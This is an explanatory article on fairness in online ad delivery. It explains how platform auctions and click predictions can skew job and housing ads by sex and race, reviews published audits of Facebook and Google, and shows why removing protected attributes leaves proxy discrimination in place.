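# Fairness in ad delivery: disparate impact, proxy discrimination and the limits of neutral inputs

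## How does a platform decide who sees an ad, and where can discrimination enter?

Fairness in ad delivery, a subject in both computer science and discrimination law, concerns how online platforms such as Facebook and Google choose which users see which ads, and the differences those choices can produce by sex, race or age. For example, an employer may ask a platform to advertise a job to every adult in a city and still find that most of the people who saw the ad were men. The employer did not request that, probably no engineer at the platform did either, and none of the inputs specified sex. People disagree about whether this is discrimination and, if it is, who is discriminating.

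Early concerns focused on how advertisers chose their audiences. In 2016, journalists at the American newsroom ProPublica placed housing ads on Facebook that excluded users with particular "ethnic affinities", as *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) recounts. Lawsuits followed, and to settle them Facebook stopped advertisers of housing, jobs and credit from targeting users by age, sex or ZIP code (US postal code). Meanwhile, researchers had begun to study the part of the process that advertisers do not control. Ali and colleagues ran their own ad campaigns and found that ads with identical targeting could still reach very different audiences.

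### Targeting and delivery

An ad passes through two stages, targeting and delivery. In targeting, the advertiser provides the picture, text and budget, and specifies who may see the ad, such as people in a certain area or people who have visited its website. The users who meet these criteria are the eligible audience. In delivery, the platform chooses which of these users actually see the ad.

The platform has wide discretion over who sees an ad. An eligible audience can run to millions, while a small budget pays for a few thousand showings, so most eligible people never see the ad. On Facebook and Instagram, the platform does even more of the selecting for housing, job and credit ads, because Meta, which owns both, restricts how those advertisers can target. According to Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), they cannot target by gender, age or interests that appear to describe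 a protected group, and any area they draw on the map must have a radius of at least 15 miles.

Advertisers of ordinary goods have also been handing over the choice of audience. *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026) describes Meta's current suite of automated campaign tools. The advertiser supplies an objective, a budget, a country and some images and text, and Meta's software decides who sees which version. Any age range or interest the advertiser enters becomes a suggestion, and the practical limits are location and minimum age. According to Meta's developer documentation, the automatic audience is on by default in several common set-ups, including one in which the advertiser leaves the standard settings unchanged.

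### One auction, step by step

Suppose a woman scrolling through Facebook is about to reach an ad slot. Tens of millions of ads might fill it. Software that Meta calls Andromeda first cuts these to a few thousand that it predicts will suit her (Meta, 2024). The selection is already personalized at this stage, and an ad that is cut never enters the auction for the slot.

Larger models then score the ads that remain, and the highest score wins the slot. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, write out the formula that Meta has published:

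Total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for the result it wants, such as a click. The estimated action rate is a machine-learning model's prediction of how likely this person is to produce that result. According to Meta, its models base this prediction on the person's behaviour on and off Facebook, the content of the ad, the time of day and past interactions between people and ads. The quality score depends partly on how often people hide or report the ad and whether it uses sensational language.

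Multiplying the first two terms gives the expected value of showing the ad once. If a click is worth $10 and the chance of one is 2 per cent, each showing is worth 20 cents. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Meta engineers, uses a shorter formula with one term for the monetary value of a showing to the advertiser and another for quality.

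Suppose a job ad has a bid of $10 per click and a quality score of 0.01. The model predicts a 2 per cent chance that a certain man will click and a 1.5 per cent chance that a certain woman will. The best rival ad scores 0.18 for both of them.

| | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Bid per click | $10 | $10 |
| Predicted click rate | 2% | 1.5% |
| Bid × click rate | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Quality score | 0.01 | 0.01 |
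| Total value | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Best rival ad | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Who sees the job ad? | He does | She does not |

The two predictions differ by only half a percentage point, but just one ad can win the slot. Against a rival at 0.18, the job ad wins any user whose predicted click rate is above 1.7 per cent and loses any user below it. The woman is predicted to be three-quarters as likely to click as the man, yet in this auction he sees the ad and she does not. The advertiser would have to bid more than $11.33 to win her, compared with more than $8.50 to win him.

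Real campaigns produce less stark results, because rivals change from one auction to the next and predictions vary a good deal within each sex. But auctions can still exaggerate differences in predicted click rates. Suppose the best rival's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.10 and 0.22, and equal numbers of men and women like these two come online. The job ad then wins about 92 per cent of its auctions for the men and 50 per cent for the women, so men receive roughly 65 per cent of the showings. If showings were proportional to predicted click rates, men would receive 57 per cent.

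Competition from other ads can also split the audience. If the man and the woman have the same 2 per cent prediction, the job ad scores 0.21 for each. But if a cosmetics firm raises the best competing score for the woman to 0.25, she again misses the job ad, this time because other companies value her attention more highly. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) lists such competition among the main drivers of unequal delivery, along with predicted relevance and differences in how often groups engage with ads in general.

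### Who sets the numbers

In the example, the advertiser bid $10 for every user, but few campaigns work that way now. Under automatic bidding, the advertiser sets a budget and the platform chooses a bid for each user. Imana and colleagues point out that Meta does not report those bids, or the cost of reaching each user, to the advertiser. The advertiser cannot see the estimated action rates or quality scores either. An employer that wanted to know why its job ad had not reached the woman in the table could therefore not look up any of the figures in her column.

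Budgets affect ad delivery through what Meta calls pacing. A multiplier raises or lowers an ad's standing in the auction so that the money lasts for the whole campaign. Meta's *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023) describes how the company later used the same multiplier to narrow demographic gaps in the delivery of housing ads.

The one important instruction the advertiser still gives is the optimisation goal, the result it wants the platform to pursue. According to Meta's *Bidding Overview*, a page for software developers, the company uses this goal to decide who gets the ad. An advertiser can spend $10 to have 1,000 different people see an ad in a day, or offer $10 for each person who installs an app. In the second case, the ad goes to people more likely to install the app. An employer that chooses clicks as its goal is therefore asking for people who are likely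 to click, whether or not it has considered who they are. Choosing reach instead should make the gap in predicted clicks matter less, although advertisers would still compete for each user's attention.

Google also ranks display ads by bids, campaign goals and a quality score, according to its *About the Display Network ad auction*. The predictions keep improving. *Meta says its expanded processing capacity is driving ad results* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta credits changes to its ranking system with 8.3 per cent more ad clicks on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, and 15.7 per cent more conversions (purchases and other results that advertisers pay for). Better prediction would help the woman in the example if the model had underestimated how likely she was to click. But if women do in fact click on that ad less often than men, a more accurate model will still show it mostly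 to men.

### Counting who saw an ad

Whether an ad was delivered equally to men and women can depend on whether one counts impressions or reach. Impressions are the number of times the ad was shown, including repeat showings to the same user. Reach is the number of different people who saw it at least once, so an ad shown 1,000 times to one person has 1,000 impressions and a reach of one. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), an explainer for the American non-profit Upturn, gives that example and a second one, in which 100 men see a job ad once each and one woman sees it 100 times. Men and women have then received equal numbers of impressions, but 100 times as many men have seen the ad.

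Whether a gap exists can therefore depend on the measure used. Ali and colleagues measured reach in their experiments, while impressions were the measure in the settlement that required Meta to even out the delivery of its housing ads.

Researchers define skew as the difference between a group's share of an ad's delivery and its share of a stated baseline, often the eligible audience. An ad whose viewers are 60 per cent women shows no skew if women make up 60 per cent of the people who could have seen it. The same delivery might show a clear skew towards women if the baseline were a city's adult population.

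### What the law means by discrimination

Whether a measured skew counts as discrimination is a legal or moral judgement. In American law, a protected class is a group that shares a trait, such as race, sex, religion or disability, on the basis of which the law forbids discrimination. Meta's list, compiled from major federal and state laws, also includes military service, breastfeeding and smoking. A rule or an input is facially neutral if it does not explicitly refer to a protected class.

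Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, as when an employer tells a platform to hide a job ad from women. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected class. A standard example is a minimum height for warehouse staff, which applies to everyone but excludes far more women than men. Where disparate impact doctrine applies, such a practice is unlawful if it lacks sufficient justification, even if nobody intended harm.

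A proxy is a neutral input, or a combination of inputs, that carries information about a protected trait. ZIP codes are a familiar example in the United States, where many neighbourhoods are racially segregated. A proxy can be involved in either kind of discrimination, depending on why it is used. A landlord who picks certain ZIP codes to avoid Black tenants is treating people differently because of race, even though he selects by location. When a model relies on ZIP codes because they help predict clicks, there is no such intent, and a complaint will more naturally concern the effect.

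If a shampoo ad is shown mostly to women, a man who misses it loses very little, because he can still find the shampoo in a shop. Someone who never hears of a job or a flat cannot apply for it, and may never know they missed it. Missing one such ad may do no harm, but the same prediction can keep similar ads from that person for years, in markets where past exclusion has already left some groups behind. American law reflects this difference by prohibiting discrimination against certain protected classes in advertising for housing, employment and credit.

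Researchers and advocates often speak of opportunity ads, a wider category that covers any important life chance. Ebadolahi includes insurance, education and health care. Corpus and Koenecke extend the concern to ads for public services, which discrimination law does not cover. They argue that an outreach campaign can deepen the disparity it was meant to reduce. Platforms use narrower categories. Meta's *Discriminatory Practices* policy requires advertisers in the United States to declare ads for housing, employment or financial products and to use only approved targeting options for them. An ad for a university course falls outside those categories.

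### Where discrimination can enter

Meta's white paper usefully divides possible fairness problems into targeting choices, delivery inputs and delivery outcomes. Discrimination is easiest to see in targeting, because an advertiser that excludes a group leaves a record of it. Platforms also addressed targeting first.

Delivery inputs are the data the models use to make predictions. Using a person's sex as an input may make click predictions more accurate, which raises little concern for shampoo ads but more for job ads. For housing, employment and credit ads in the United States and Canada, Meta set out to find and remove inputs based on users' self-reported protected traits, inputs whose names suggested such traits, and interest categories it had already withdrawn from advertisers.

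Delivery outcomes can still differ between groups. Some of the difference may be error, since a model trained on data from too few women may underestimate their interest in a job, and better data would correct that. But the difference may also come from accurate predictions. In Meta's own example, women who have had fewer role models in physics may express less interest in the career, click less on the ads and so see fewer of them. The system then passes an old disadvantage on to the next applicants.

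The woman who missed the job ad may be in either position, and she could not tell which from the auction. The advertiser did not exclude her, and the model may have had no record of her sex. Meta acknowledges that such differences "may be reasonable at first glance", for example when younger people see more of certain kinds of job ad because they click on them more. Ebadolahi argues that if a platform uses a protected trait, or a proxy for one, to steer an opportunity ad away from a group, it may be breaking the laws on both disparate impact and intentional discrimination, whatever the advertiser intended.

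## Do neutrally targeted ads reach groups unequally, and why?

Researchers have repeatedly found that ads with neutral targeting reach men and women, or Black and white users, in unequal proportions. In a 2024 Google campaign, a state agency wanted to reach men and women equally, but Corpus and Koenecke found that its ads went more to users whom Google had labelled male.

The cause is harder to establish. Competition, predicted response and real differences in engagement can all produce the same skew, and advertisers cannot tell from their own campaign reports which are responsible. Experiments from 2012 to 2022 began to separate these causes. Platforms have since rebuilt much of their software, so the exact percentages are out of date, but auditors still use the methods.

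### Arrest ads and Black names

In 2012, searching for a person's name often brought up an ad from a company selling public records. When Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard University, searched for her own name, one ad read "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?". The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, had no arrest record for her. Searches for three women called Kristen produced no Instant Checkmate ads, although the company held arrest records for two of them.

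Sweeney's *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013) tested whether this was a pattern, using 63 first names that earlier research had linked mainly to Black or white babies, such as DeShawn and Jill. Sweeney collected 2,184 full names of real people with these first names from professional web pages and an online people directory. Among the photographs she found, 88 per cent of those for Black-associated names showed Black people, and 96 per cent of those for white-associated names showed white people. She then searched for each full name once on Google and once on the Reuters website, which carried ads supplied by Google.

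On the Reuters site, 291 of the 488 Instant Checkmate ads for Black-associated names contained the word "arrest" (60 per cent), compared with 308 of 638 for white-associated names (48 per cent). On Google, 335 of 366 ads for Black-associated names suggested an arrest (92 per cent), compared with 53 of 66 for white-associated names (80 per cent). Neither difference is likely to be due to chance. There were exceptions, such as Dustin, a name given mostly to white babies, for which 81 per cent of the ads on the Reuters site mentioned arrest.

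The Google figures also show a much larger gap, with Instant Checkmate's ads appearing for about 44 per cent of the Black-associated names and 5 per cent of the white-associated ones. But according to Google's explanation of the ads, the advertiser had asked for those exact first and last names, so this gap may simply reflect which names the company paid for.

Sweeney suggested how the difference in wording could arise without anyone intending it. An advertiser could give Google several versions of an ad, which Google would treat equally at first before showing more often whichever version attracted more clicks. If people searching for Black-associated names clicked more on the arrest version, Google's software would start to show it more often for those names. Instant Checkmate told her that it had supplied the same wording for groups of last names, regardless of first name, which would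 fit this account. She could not check this, and left open whether the cause was the company, Google or the people clicking.

Her study also differs from later ones in that the people at risk of harm were those whose names someone typed in, regardless of who saw the ad. It is therefore evidence that delivery can treat groups differently, but not that an ad reaches one group less than another.

### A science careers ad that fewer women saw

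In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) studied who saw an ad, and proposed an explanation for unequal delivery that does not depend on a model predicting that women are less likely to respond. They worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), which ran the same ad on Facebook in 191 countries. The ad offered "Information about STEM careers" and was targeted at both men and women aged 18 and over. The website bid at most 20 cents per click at first, then raised this limit to as much as 60 cents in 29 countries, many of them wealthy, where too few people had seen the ad.

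Men received about 2.53 million impressions and women 1.98 million, so men received 28 per cent more. The difference was largest among people aged 35 to 44.

| Age | Men's impressions per 100 for women | Men's click rate | Women's click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 115 | 0.15% | 0.18% |
| 25–34 | 134 | 0.13% | 0.15% |
| 35–44 | 145 | 0.12% | 0.17% |
| 45–54 | 137 | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 55–64 | 119 | 0.15% | 0.21% |
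| 65 and over | 125 | 0.16% | 0.21% |

Women who saw the ad tended to see it more times than men did, so impression counts understate how many women never saw it.

Women clicked at a higher rate than men in every age group, so click rates do not explain why more men saw the ad. Facebook did not lack suitable women either. Its advertising tool estimated that an advertiser could reach 33 million women in the United States who were interested in science or engineering, compared with 26 million men. Lambrecht and Tucker also considered whether the software had learned local prejudice about women's work. If so, the gap should have been smaller in countries where more women had jobs or schooling, or where the World Bank rated equality between the sexes more highly. They found no such relationship, although the World Bank's equality index covered only 42 of the countries.

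Lambrecht and Tucker concluded that the likely cause was price. They collected the bids that Facebook suggests to advertisers for men and women of different ages. The suggested bids were higher on average for women, especially in the age group where the ad had missed the most women. This may be because women are more likely than men to buy something after clicking on an ad, as they were in data from one online retailer. An advertiser that offers the same maximum bid for everyone will then lose more of the auctions for women. The STEM website paid almost exactly the same for a click from either sex, about 12 cents, which is consistent with losing the expensive auctions rather than paying more to win them. Similar ads on three other platforms also reached more men than women.

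Women's higher click rate does not necessarily mean they were more interested in the ad, because Facebook had already selected which women saw it. In the earlier auction example, the job ad reached men whose predicted click rate was above 1.7 per cent. For women, the threshold would be 2.4 per cent because the cosmetics firm was also competing for them. The women who saw the ad would then click more often than the men who saw it, even if women in general were no more interested than men.

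Women's higher click rate is therefore consistent with women costing more to reach, but also with a model that underestimates their chance of clicking. Suppose prices were equal and the model put every woman's chance of clicking a quarter too low. A woman would then need a true click rate of nearly 2.3 per cent to pass the 1.7 per cent threshold. Again, fewer women would see the ad, and those who did would click more often.

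Lambrecht and Tucker have some evidence that avoids this problem. They showed the ad to 152 Americans on a website for paid online tasks and asked how likely they would be to click. Men's and women's answers did not differ significantly. But this was a small survey about imagined clicks, and suggested bids are only a proxy for the prices that rival advertisers offered. Their case for price is persuasive, but they made it by ruling out other explanations and did not test it by changing the price.

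### Changing one thing at a time

Ali and colleagues ran one Facebook ad with daily budgets of $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50, several times at each level, and kept its content and eligible audience the same. The share of men among the people it reached fell from more than 55 per cent with the smallest budgets to less than 45 per cent with the largest.

The share of men fell as the budget rose, with a correlation of −0.88 when the ad targeted all adult users in the United States and −0.73 when it targeted audiences made from random phone numbers. The ad did not change, so its content cannot explain why the share of men did. The result fits Lambrecht and Tucker's account, in which an advertiser with little money loses the auctions to show ads to women.

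To study the effect of content, Ali and colleagues kept the budget fixed and changed the ad. This approach, called a paired-ad audit, has become a standard method for researchers outside the platforms. They run two ads that differ in one respect, such as the picture, and compare who sees each. The ads run at the same time, with the same budget, objective and eligible audience, so both face the same conditions even if women cost more to reach that afternoon or spend less time online than men. A difference between the two audiences that is too large to be chance should therefore come from the difference between the ads.

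In one pair of ads, one promoted bodybuilding and the other cosmetics. When the ads contained only a link and a blank image, men made up 48 per cent of the audience for bodybuilding and 40 per cent for cosmetics. Adding text and a headline made little difference. But when the researchers added pictures, the bodybuilding ad's audience was more than 75 per cent male and the cosmetics ad's was more than 90 per cent female.

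Early clicks cannot easily explain the skew. If men clicked on the bodybuilding ad in the first few minutes, Facebook's software could have learned to show it to more men, but the skew was present from the beginning of each run. The researchers also swapped the pictures on two running ads after about six and a half hours. Within an hour the male and female shares of the audience had reversed, although the rates at which men and women clicked had not changed significantly.

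### Pictures that people could not see

The next experiment prevented people from reacting to the pictures. Ali and colleagues chose five pictures that, by stereotype, were likely to interest men and five likely to interest women, and made copies that were 98 per cent transparent. On Facebook these copies looked like blank white squares, but the files still contained the pictures.

The researchers used reach as the advertising objective. When they chose traffic, an objective meant to get clicks, Facebook adjusted the contrast, which made the pictures visible again.

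Among all adult users in the United States, the ads with pictures aimed at men reached an audience that was about 58 per cent male, compared with 44 per cent for those aimed at women. The audiences for the transparent copies were statistically indistinguishable from those for the visible originals. The transparent copies all looked like white squares to people, so Facebook's software probably analysed the image files and predicted which users they would suit. This happened even though the ads were set to optimise for reach instead of clicks.

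The gap also grew with the size of the eligible audience. It was about 4 percentage points in the audiences made from random phone numbers, which contained hundreds of thousands of users, and 14 points among all American adults. Broad targeting gives the platform more people to choose from, so it may be less fair than it looks.

This experiment by Ali and colleagues shows that Facebook's software steers an ad according to its picture before it has data on how people respond to that ad. It does not show that the software's predictions were wrong. Facebook's models had presumably learned from earlier ads, in which people could see the pictures, and men may really have clicked more on pictures of weights.

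### Finding out who is Black or white

Facebook tells advertisers the age, sex and region of the people they reach, but not their race, so Ali and colleagues used region as a proxy for race. They used North Carolina's public voter register, which includes voters' self-reported race, to list 400,000 white voters from the areas around Wilmington and Raleigh and 400,000 Black voters from other areas, including Charlotte and Greensboro. They uploaded this list to Facebook as the eligible audience. If Facebook reported that someone in Raleigh had seen the ad, the researchers counted that person as white, because the list included no Black voters from Raleigh.

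They made a second list with the regions reversed. If people in Charlotte were more interested in luxury flats than people in Raleigh, the first list alone would make this look like greater interest among Black users. The second list would produce the opposite error, so running the ad to both lists largely cancels out the regional difference.

The method has two limitations. About a tenth of the ads reached people outside the chosen regions, perhaps because they were travelling or had moved, and the researchers could not infer those people's race. They also limited the lists to voters who described themselves as Black or white, so the results do not cover other groups.

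### Jobs and homes

Ali and colleagues then advertised 11 types of job, linking each ad to real vacancies. They made five versions of each ad, showing either a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman or no person. They optimised the ads for clicks and ran them at the same time, with the same eligible audience.

Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white, while ads for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85 per cent female. The audience for taxi driver ads was 75 per cent Black. Ads for janitors reached an audience that was more than 65 per cent female and more than 75 per cent Black.

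Price alone cannot explain these results. Anyone eligible for the lumber ads was also eligible for the cashier ads, and rival advertisers were competing for the same people. If the cause were that women were more expensive to reach, all the job ads should have reached fewer women. Instead, the lumber ads went overwhelmingly to men and the cashier ads overwhelmingly to women, so the platform must have been taking the ads' content into account.

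The figures for race are less reliable than those for sex. For the job ads, the researchers used a larger list with white voters from one set of regions and Black voters from another, and they didn't repeat the test with the regions swapped. A regional difference in demand for taxi work could therefore have looked like a racial difference.

The ads for homes did use both lists. They offered cheap or luxury properties, to rent or to buy, and the shares of men and women reached hardly differed from ad to ad. The racial mix differed more, with an audience that was about 27 per cent white for luxury rentals and 49 per cent white for cheap houses to buy.

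The gap of about 22 percentage points between the two housing ads is evidence that content mattered, because both ads ran under the same conditions. The difference between either ad's figure and 50 per cent should not be treated as skew. The lists contained equal numbers of Black and white voters, but when the researchers ran an unrelated ad linking to Google's home page at the same time, more than 70 per cent of the people who saw it were also Black. More of the Black voters may have had Facebook accounts, or they may have been cheaper to reach.

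Ali and colleagues wrote all these ads themselves and do not claim that every lumber company's ads reach the same kind of audience. The jobs they advertised also required different skills and experience. Later audits addressed this by pairing jobs that require the same qualifications.

### The face in the ad

Employers who want a more diverse workforce often show a Black worker or a woman in their job ads. For *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization* (2022), Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues tested how this affects who sees an ad. They bought 100 stock photographs, five for every combination of race (Black or white), sex and five age bands, from children to elderly people. They put each photograph into an otherwise identical Facebook ad for a guide to careers in project management.

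The researchers inferred race from voter records in Florida and North Carolina, and ran every ad to two lists, with the race assigned to each state reversed in the second. Choosing two distant states instead of neighbouring regions reduced the number of people counted in the wrong place. Fewer than 1 per cent of impressions occurred outside the two states.

When the photograph in a Facebook ad showed a Black person, 74 per cent of the audience was Black, compared with 56 per cent when it showed a white person. Pictures of older people generally reached older users. But Facebook did not always show people faces like their own. Men made up 57 per cent of the audience for pictures of teenage girls, and men over 55 saw far more ads with young women than with young men. Pictures of children went more to women.

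Photographs differ in lighting, clothes and expression, any of which might influence a prediction. Kaplan and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with artificial faces, this time among users under 45. They used an image-generating neural network to change a face's apparent race, sex or age while keeping its clothes and background much the same. Ads with Black adult faces reached an audience that was 81 per cent Black on average, compared with 50 per cent for white adult faces. The control was imperfect, since changing a male face to a female one also tended to broaden the smile. Still, the racial difference closely matched the one found with stock photographs in the same age range.

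Finally, they put the artificial faces into ads for the 11 jobs that Ali and colleagues had used. The ad for lumber work reached an audience that was 55 per cent Black when it showed a Black man's face and 28 per cent Black when it showed a white man's. Across all 11 jobs, replacing a white woman's face with a Black woman's raised the Black share of the audience by 14 percentage points. The effect was smaller for men's faces, but still statistically significant.

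Job ads that pictured a woman were not reliably shown to more women, so an employer could not assume that a photograph of a female logger would offset the tendency of lumber ads to reach men.

Kaplan and colleagues cite earlier research in which pictures of diverse staff attracted more minority applicants without discouraging others. That research concerns how people react to an ad they see, but on Facebook the picture also affects who sees it. An employer that chooses a photograph of a white man may therefore reach fewer Black users without realising it.

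### Separating the causes

The best evidence that competition for a group's attention affects who sees an ad comes from the budget experiment, in which ads with larger budgets reached a larger share of women. Lambrecht and Tucker's suggested bids provide a plausible reason. Changing the budget shifted the male share by about 10 percentage points, far less than the differences between the job ads. Outside researchers can only infer competition indirectly, because they cannot see rival bids or the auctions their own ads lost.

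The strongest evidence that predicted response contributes to unequal delivery comes from the nearly transparent pictures, because people's reactions to them could not have differed. The experiments that swapped pictures on running ads support the same explanation. The experiments with artificial faces show that the apparent race of one person in a picture can by itself substantially change the audience.

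Real differences in engagement are the hardest to demonstrate from outside the platform. The most natural example comes from ads that Ali and colleagues ran for lists of best-selling albums. The ad for country music reached an audience that was 80 per cent white, compared with 13 per cent for hip-hop and about 45 per cent for a general top 30. The researchers acknowledge that the predictions were working as intended if musical tastes differ in this way, but they did not measure anyone's tastes.

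Click rates cannot show whether white users really are more likely to click on ads for country albums, because they come only from people to whom Facebook chose to show the ad. To test this, Facebook could show the ad to random samples of Black and white users and check the model's predictions against their clicks. An ordinary advertiser cannot run this test because it cannot tell Facebook to ignore its own predictions.

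Groups may also differ in how readily they click on ads of any kind. In Kaplan and colleagues' first experiment, users aged 45 and over made up 58 per cent of the eligible audience but more than 70 per cent of those who saw the ads. Older people may click more, spend more time on Facebook or cost less to reach. A paired-ad audit is good at detecting the effect of an ad's content because it deliberately cancels out all of these influences, but for the same reason it can't distinguish between them.

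We also can't simply assign each cause a percentage of the skew, because the causes interact when the auction multiplies the bid by the predicted response. A high price for women's attention most hurts an ad that the model predicts women will ignore, while an ad with a strong predicted response may still win.

Even measuring the skew is difficult for race. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, note that auditors often have no data on users' race, age or sex. Both Ali and colleagues and Kaplan and colleagues used public voter records instead, so their findings on which racial groups saw the ads all come from Florida and North Carolina.

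These experiments also don't show which facts about a user the software based its predictions on. Many people had told Facebook their sex, and its models may have used that to predict who would like a picture of a bodybuilder. But the models could also have identified much the same audience from the pages people had visited and the ads they had clicked on.

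## Why does removing protected attributes not remove the skew?

If a platform's models show a job ad mostly to men, an obvious remedy is to stop giving the models each user's sex. Computer scientists call this fairness through unawareness, or blindness. Meta similarly set out to remove self-reported protected traits from the models that deliver housing, employment and credit ads.

Removing gender from a model's inputs, an approach called unawareness, guarantees that a man and a woman with otherwise identical records get the same prediction. But men and women as groups differ in which pages they follow, what they buy and when they are online, and a model can learn from those differences. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) reports that unawareness has little support among researchers because machine learning can in effect recreate the hidden attribute from the other data.

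### How weak signals add up

Suppose a platform has equal numbers of men and women and stores yes-or-no facts about them, such as whether they follow a certain football page. Each fact correctly indicates a person's sex 60 per cent of the time, so 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women follow the page. Suppose also that the facts are independent within each sex, so that one misleading fact about a person doesn't make another more likely.

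One such signal is a poor guide, since a coin toss would be right half the time. An engineer checking the inputs one by one would see that two in five of the page's followers are women, and would probably keep it. But the engineer could also combine ten signals by majority vote, tossing a coin if they split five against five:

Chance of a correct vote = chance that more than half are right + ½ × chance that exactly half are right

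With ten signals, a majority vote is right about 73 per cent of the time, which is 63.3 per cent from clear majorities plus half of the 20.1 per cent that are ties. With a hundred signals, it is right about 98 per cent of the time. A typical man has about 60 of the hundred signals pointing to "man", give or take five, so the count rarely falls below 50. Deleting any ten of the hundred barely lowers the accuracy, because a vote of the remaining 90 is still right about 97 per cent of the time.

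A click predictor does not need to guess anyone's sex to make use of this. It only needs to learn how often people with different records click. In the earlier auction, the job ad won any user whose predicted click rate was above 1.7 per cent. Suppose that every man's true rate is 2 per cent and every woman's is 1.5 per cent, and that the signals have no connection with clicking except through sex. An accurate model would then produce these results:

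| What the model knows about each user | Men who see the ad | Women who see the ad |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| Ten signals | 83% | 37% |
| A hundred signals | 98% | 3% |
| Sex | 100% | 0% |

If the model has no information, it predicts 1.75 per cent for everyone and the ad wins every auction. Giving it a hundred weak signals makes delivery almost as unequal as using sex directly would.

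Inputs in real data often overlap. Someone who follows one football page probably follows others, so the second page adds little information. But large systems can use thousands of inputs, and some reveal far more than a 60 per cent signal. The example also assumes that sex helps predict clicks. If men and women were equally likely to click, reconstructing their sex would not improve a model's click predictions, however much the data revealed about it.

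### Facebook's Special Ad Audiences

A legal settlement led Facebook to run something close to this experiment. In March 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance, an American civil-rights organisation, and others sued the company for letting landlords and estate agents exclude protected groups from housing ads. When they settled a year later, Facebook agreed to change several targeting tools, including Lookalike Audiences.

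An advertiser using Lookalike Audiences uploads a list of people, such as its customers, and Facebook finds other users who share "common qualities" with them. For housing, employment and credit ads, Facebook replaced Lookalike Audiences with a version called Special Ad Audiences. Under the settlement, the new tool could not consider users' age, sex, relationship status, religious or political views, school, ZIP code or "interested in" field. It could still consider their country, region, profession and field of study, and Facebook said the tool looked for similar online behaviour.

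In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019), Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues tested whether removing those fields made the audiences less skewed. They used public voter records to make lists of 10,000 people with a known mix of men and women, gave each list to both tools, and showed the resulting audiences the same ad for Google's search page. If the removed fields had caused the skew, the Special Ad audiences should have been much more balanced.

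Special Ad Audiences were only slightly more balanced than Lookalike audiences. When the list contained only women, the ad's audience was 96.1 per cent female with the Lookalike tool and 91.2 per cent with Special Ad Audiences. When it contained only men, the audience was over 99 per cent male with Lookalike and over 95 per cent with Special Ad Audiences. Age followed the same pattern, as a list of voters aged 18 to 24 produced audiences with an average age of about 22 with both tools.

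These figures include any skew that Facebook added in delivery. For instance, when a Lookalike audience was built from a half-male list, about 70 per cent of the people who saw the ad were male. But delivery affected both tools, so comparing them is still informative.

Facebook does not report race or politics to advertisers, so Sapiezynski and colleagues measured how much the audiences overlapped with voter lists. They built audiences from 10,000 North Carolina voters of one group, then used Facebook's estimates of potential reach to work out how many people on much larger voter lists were in each audience.

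| Voters on the original list | Voters then found in the audience | Lookalike | Special Ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black / white | 61% / 16% | 62% / 12% |
| White | Black / white | 17% / 42% | 10% / 36% |
| Democrats | Democrats / Republicans | 52% / 32% | 42% / 26% |
| Republicans | Democrats / Republicans | 28% / 50% | 25% / 47% |

People on the list of Black voters were about five times as likely as people on the white list to be included in the Special Ad audience built from Black voters, even though the tool could not use ZIP codes. Repeating the test with 20 separate samples for each race gave a similar result, and the Special Ad audiences were slightly less skewed than the Lookalike ones. The evidence for skew by race is weaker than for skew by sex, because most people in these audiences were not on the North Carolina lists and the researchers did not know their race.

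Employers also have skewed lists, so the skew matters even if a tool asked to find people similar to 10,000 women has arguably done its job by finding women. The researchers imagined an employer seeking recruits similar to its current staff, using Facebook as the example. They generated more than 12 million possible email addresses ending in @fb.com, and Facebook matched about 11,000 of them to users. In the resulting Special Ad audience, 88 per cent of the people who saw a job ad were men, compared with 54 per cent for an audience built from random phone numbers. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48 per cent, compared with 15 per cent.

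Ad delivery can skew even when the advertiser uploads no list. A click predictor learns from the people who clicked on similar ads before, and if most of them were men, it will favour users whose records resemble theirs. An ad's content can skew delivery further. When Sapiezynski and colleagues advertised different jobs to the Special Ad audience built from random phone numbers, ads for supermarket jobs went to 72 per cent women and ads for artificial intelligence jobs to 66 per cent men.

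The researchers attributed the skew to the way complex prediction systems normally work. They did not think Facebook had built the tool incorrectly or broken the settlement. Meta later agreed to retire the tool under a 2022 settlement with the US government.

In August 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed a rule that would have given companies a new defence against claims that their models had a disparate impact. A company could show that its inputs did not rely in any material part on "substitutes or close proxies" for protected classes, and that the model predicted a valid objective such as credit risk. Sapiezynski and colleagues argued that their results showed why this was a mistake. In the earlier example, each of the hundred signals could pass a check for close proxies, even though together they identified almost everyone's sex.

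### Labels and features

Removing an attribute also leaves the rest of the training process unchanged. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) examines how each stage of building a model can disadvantage a protected group without anyone intending it.

The developer first has to turn a vague aim into something measurable. An employer wants "good" staff, but a model needs a target such as monthly sales or length of service, and some targets may disadvantage a protected group more than others. Similarly, a model that predicts clicks on a job ad may favour different people from one that predicts completed applications, even with the same inputs.

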